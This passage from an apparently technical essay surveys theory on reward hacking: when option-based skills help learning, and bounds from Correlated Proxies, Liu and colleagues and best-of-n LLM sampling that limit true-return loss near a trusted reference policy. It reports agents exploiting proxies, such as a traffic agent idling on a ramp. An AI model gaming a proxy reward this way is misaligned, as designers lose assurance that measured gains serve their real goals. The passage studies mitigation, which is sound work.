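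Because the conditions apply to each skill separately, they could be combined with the bound on damage. Cipollone and colleagues train a skill to maximise reward within its block, subject to a minimum chance of reaching each neighbouring block. A designer could add the constraint that the skill change at most $e$ protected variables on average. Skills that satisfied all the constraints would limit both the loss of proxy return and the hidden damage.

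Cipollone and colleagues don't consider damage, and a skill that meets every constraint may not exist. If the only way into the kitchen leads over a plant, the agent must either damage the plant or stay out of the kitchen. Cipollone and colleagues' agent also learns its skills partly from the task reward, whereas focused skills are fully learned before there is a task.

The same paper shows that a simplified model shortens the problem only when the agent stays in each block for a while and rewards are rare. If a skill can leave some block in a single step, $\bar\gamma$ can't be lower than $\gamma$, and the agent has to look as many decisions ahead as before. Rewards are rare enough in the gridworld tasks, where the agent earns nothing until it succeeds.

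### When a good policy is quicker to find

An agent may have all the skills it needs and still take too long to learn how to combine them. Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, compare upper bounds on regret, the total return that an agent misses while it learns. With a fixed set of skills, the bound for their algorithm grows like the left-hand expression below. The right-hand expression is for a similar algorithm that chooses single actions:

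$$H\sqrt{S\,O\,K\,d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H\sqrt{S\,A\,K\,H}.$$

The environment has $S$ states, and the agent has $O$ skills and $A$ single actions. It learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, choosing a skill $d$ times per episode on average. Skills lower the bound if $Od$ is less than $AH$. In ForageWorld, an agent that has 16 skills and makes six choices per episode has $Od = 96$, compared with $AH = 240$ for single actions, which lowers the bound by 37 percent. At 15 choices per episode, when skills last only four steps on average, $Od$ is also 240 and skills no longer lower the bound.

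This calculation assumes the agent already has the skills. When the agent also has to learn them, the bound of Drappo and colleagues gains a second term, which grows with the length and number of the skills. As a rough estimate for ForageWorld, with the remaining coefficients set to 1, the combined bound is about 10 percent lower than the bound for single moves when skills last 10 steps, but about 22 percent higher when they last 20, because long skills are themselves hard to learn. Skills that aren't worth learning for one task may still be worth learning if the agent can use them for many.

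Skills also have to suit the task. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) studies deterministic environments where the agent earns a reward only at a goal. It defines learning difficulty as the number of available actions times the average length of the shortest solution. Adding skills shortens solutions but increases the number of actions.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how far skills can compress the solutions, for instance by letting many starting states share one. Li and colleagues measure the opposite, incompressibility. They prove that if an agent with $|A_0|$ single actions gains skills and then has $|A_+|$ actions in total, its learning difficulty changes by a factor of at least

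$$\frac{|A_+|\,\log|A_0|}{|A_0|\,\log|A_+|} \times \text{incompressibility}.$$

For four moves and 16 added skills, the fraction is about 2.3, so learning can become easier only if incompressibility is below 0.43. If the solutions have too little in common, every set of fixed action sequences makes learning harder.

Skills can improve exploration under less strict conditions, because they can make a random agent more likely to find the goal even when they make learning from experience harder. This fits the results from Atari and NetHack, where better exploration explained most of the gain. Li and colleagues also tested 31 sets of fixed action sequences in each of four environments, including a small Rubik's cube. The best set helped less in environments with higher incompressibility.

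Other work supports the same conclusion. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that a hierarchy needs more data than an ordinary policy if its skills have to account for every possible sequence of single actions. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues note that agents with skills typically learn faster but end up performing somewhat worse.

The two parts of the candidate theorem have conflicting requirements. Li and colleagues' agents keep their single actions, so they can still carry out any policy, and $x$ is zero. But the bound on damage holds only if the controller can't use those actions. A combined theorem would have to show that careful skills alone are enough for good performance, even with the detours they take around plants and the steps they take to return to where they started.

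### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can also limit an agent by penalising it for behaving too differently from a policy the designer trusts, without removing any of its actions. *Correlated Proxies* gives a guarantee for this approach. The guarantee starts from a reference policy, which Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, describes as the behaviour a designer may have had in mind when writing the proxy. In traffic control, this could be ordinary human driving, under which higher speeds usually mean shorter commutes.

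Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is the visit count from earlier, scaled so that all the values add up to 1. A proxy $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if the two have a correlation of $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r.$$

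Here $J(\pi, R)$ is the average reward over a policy's visits, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. An agent hacks such a proxy when its true return is lower than the reference policy's. The definition allows the proxy and true rewards to disagree completely where the reference policy never goes. The traffic agent found its exploit there, by stopping on a ramp indefinitely, which human drivers almost never do.

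The paper's main theorem limits how much true return an agent can lose. Let $p$ be the agent's gain in proxy return over the reference, and let $t$ be its gain in true return. Both are in standard deviations of the reward in question under the reference policy. Then

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{p - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}}{r}.$$

The square root depends on the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies spend their time. The divergence is zero if the new policy visits everything as often as the reference does, and very large if it spends much of its time where the reference rarely goes. If the right side is positive, the agent has improved on the reference by the designer's standard, even though nobody has measured the true reward.

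Comparing visits is safer than comparing individual choices. An insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at every step makes similar choices, but over many hours the patient's glucose can leave the healthy range. The paper proves that penalizing differences in individual choices generally can't provide this kind of guarantee.

Its experiments used three of the environments from Pan and colleagues' study, a chatbot, and a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. These are the median true returns, with the best penalty weight for each method:

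| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as choices | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

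With the penalty on visits, agents beat the reference in every environment. But the researchers chose the best penalty weight using the true return, which a designer usually can't do. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any improvement. The paper constructs cases where a better policy exists under both rewards but the right side of the inequality is never positive.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

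Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published a stronger version in April 2026. They ask which of all the rewards that are $r$-correlated with the proxy would be worst for a given policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under that one. The worst case has an exact formula. In the same notation, the policy's gain in true return, $t$, is at least

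$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - p^2}.$$

For a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the two theorems guarantee these true gains:

| Chi-squared divergence | *Correlated Proxies* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The new bound is never weaker, and it helps most when the agent gains a lot of proxy reward for a small change in behaviour. In the last row, neither theorem rules out a loss.

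Liu and colleagues improved on the earlier method's worst-case return and remained competitive on the true return. They also found that the earlier agents still visited some places that the reference policy never visited. The neural network that estimates how much the two sets of visits differ had been trained too little to detect this. In such places the worst correlated reward can be arbitrarily bad, so the guarantee no longer holds.

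Nobody can measure the correlation $r$ without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The value they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If a designer assumes too high a value, the guarantee may be false.

For chatbots, a simpler way to limit the distance from a reference is to sample $n$ answers from the original model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction as $n$ grows or reverses direction only once. A designer who can measure the true reward on a sample of answers can therefore look for the turning point and stop increasing $n$ there.

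### A set of skills as the reference

None of these papers uses a skill-based policy as the reference, but their theorems suggest what would happen if one did. A reference controller that chooses among careful skills at random would, given enough episodes, try every sequence of skills, so another controller with the same skills couldn't reach any state that the reference never reaches.

Careful skills should also raise the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. Suppose each of the 4,096 possible plans of three skills counts as a single action, and 16 of them earn a proxy reward of 1. The true reward is the same, except that it is 0 if the plan tramples a plant. The correlation is about 0.97 if one of the 16 plans tramples a plant, and about 0.25 if 15 do.

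Even with the higher correlation, the guarantee depends on how the agent chooses among the successful plans. If it always runs the same one, it runs that plan 4,096 times as often as the reference does. The divergence is then 4,095, and the theorem in *Correlated Proxies* does not guarantee any improvement, because this could be the plan that tramples. If the agent runs all 16 equally often, the divergence falls to 255, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.75. The actual gain would be about 0.93.

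A skill-based reference could also let the agent keep its single moves. The agent could use them for small adjustments in places the skills often lead to, but would incur a large penalty for lingering where the skills rarely lead. This would relax one of the strictest assumptions behind the $cke$ bound, although the agent could then accept some damage in return for enough proxy reward.

The reference has to be good enough to be worth staying close to. A guarantee of doing no worse than a random controller is weak, because a random controller seldom finishes a task. A controller that people have already checked on earlier tasks would be a better reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* deals with cases where no good reference exists. It asks people to compare the agent's behaviour with that of a mediocre reference and uses their answers to correct the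 proxy.

Skills that all do the same damage would make a particularly poor reference. If every skill that fetches a berry also tramples a plant, the reference does too, and the penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would discourage the agent from walking round the plant.
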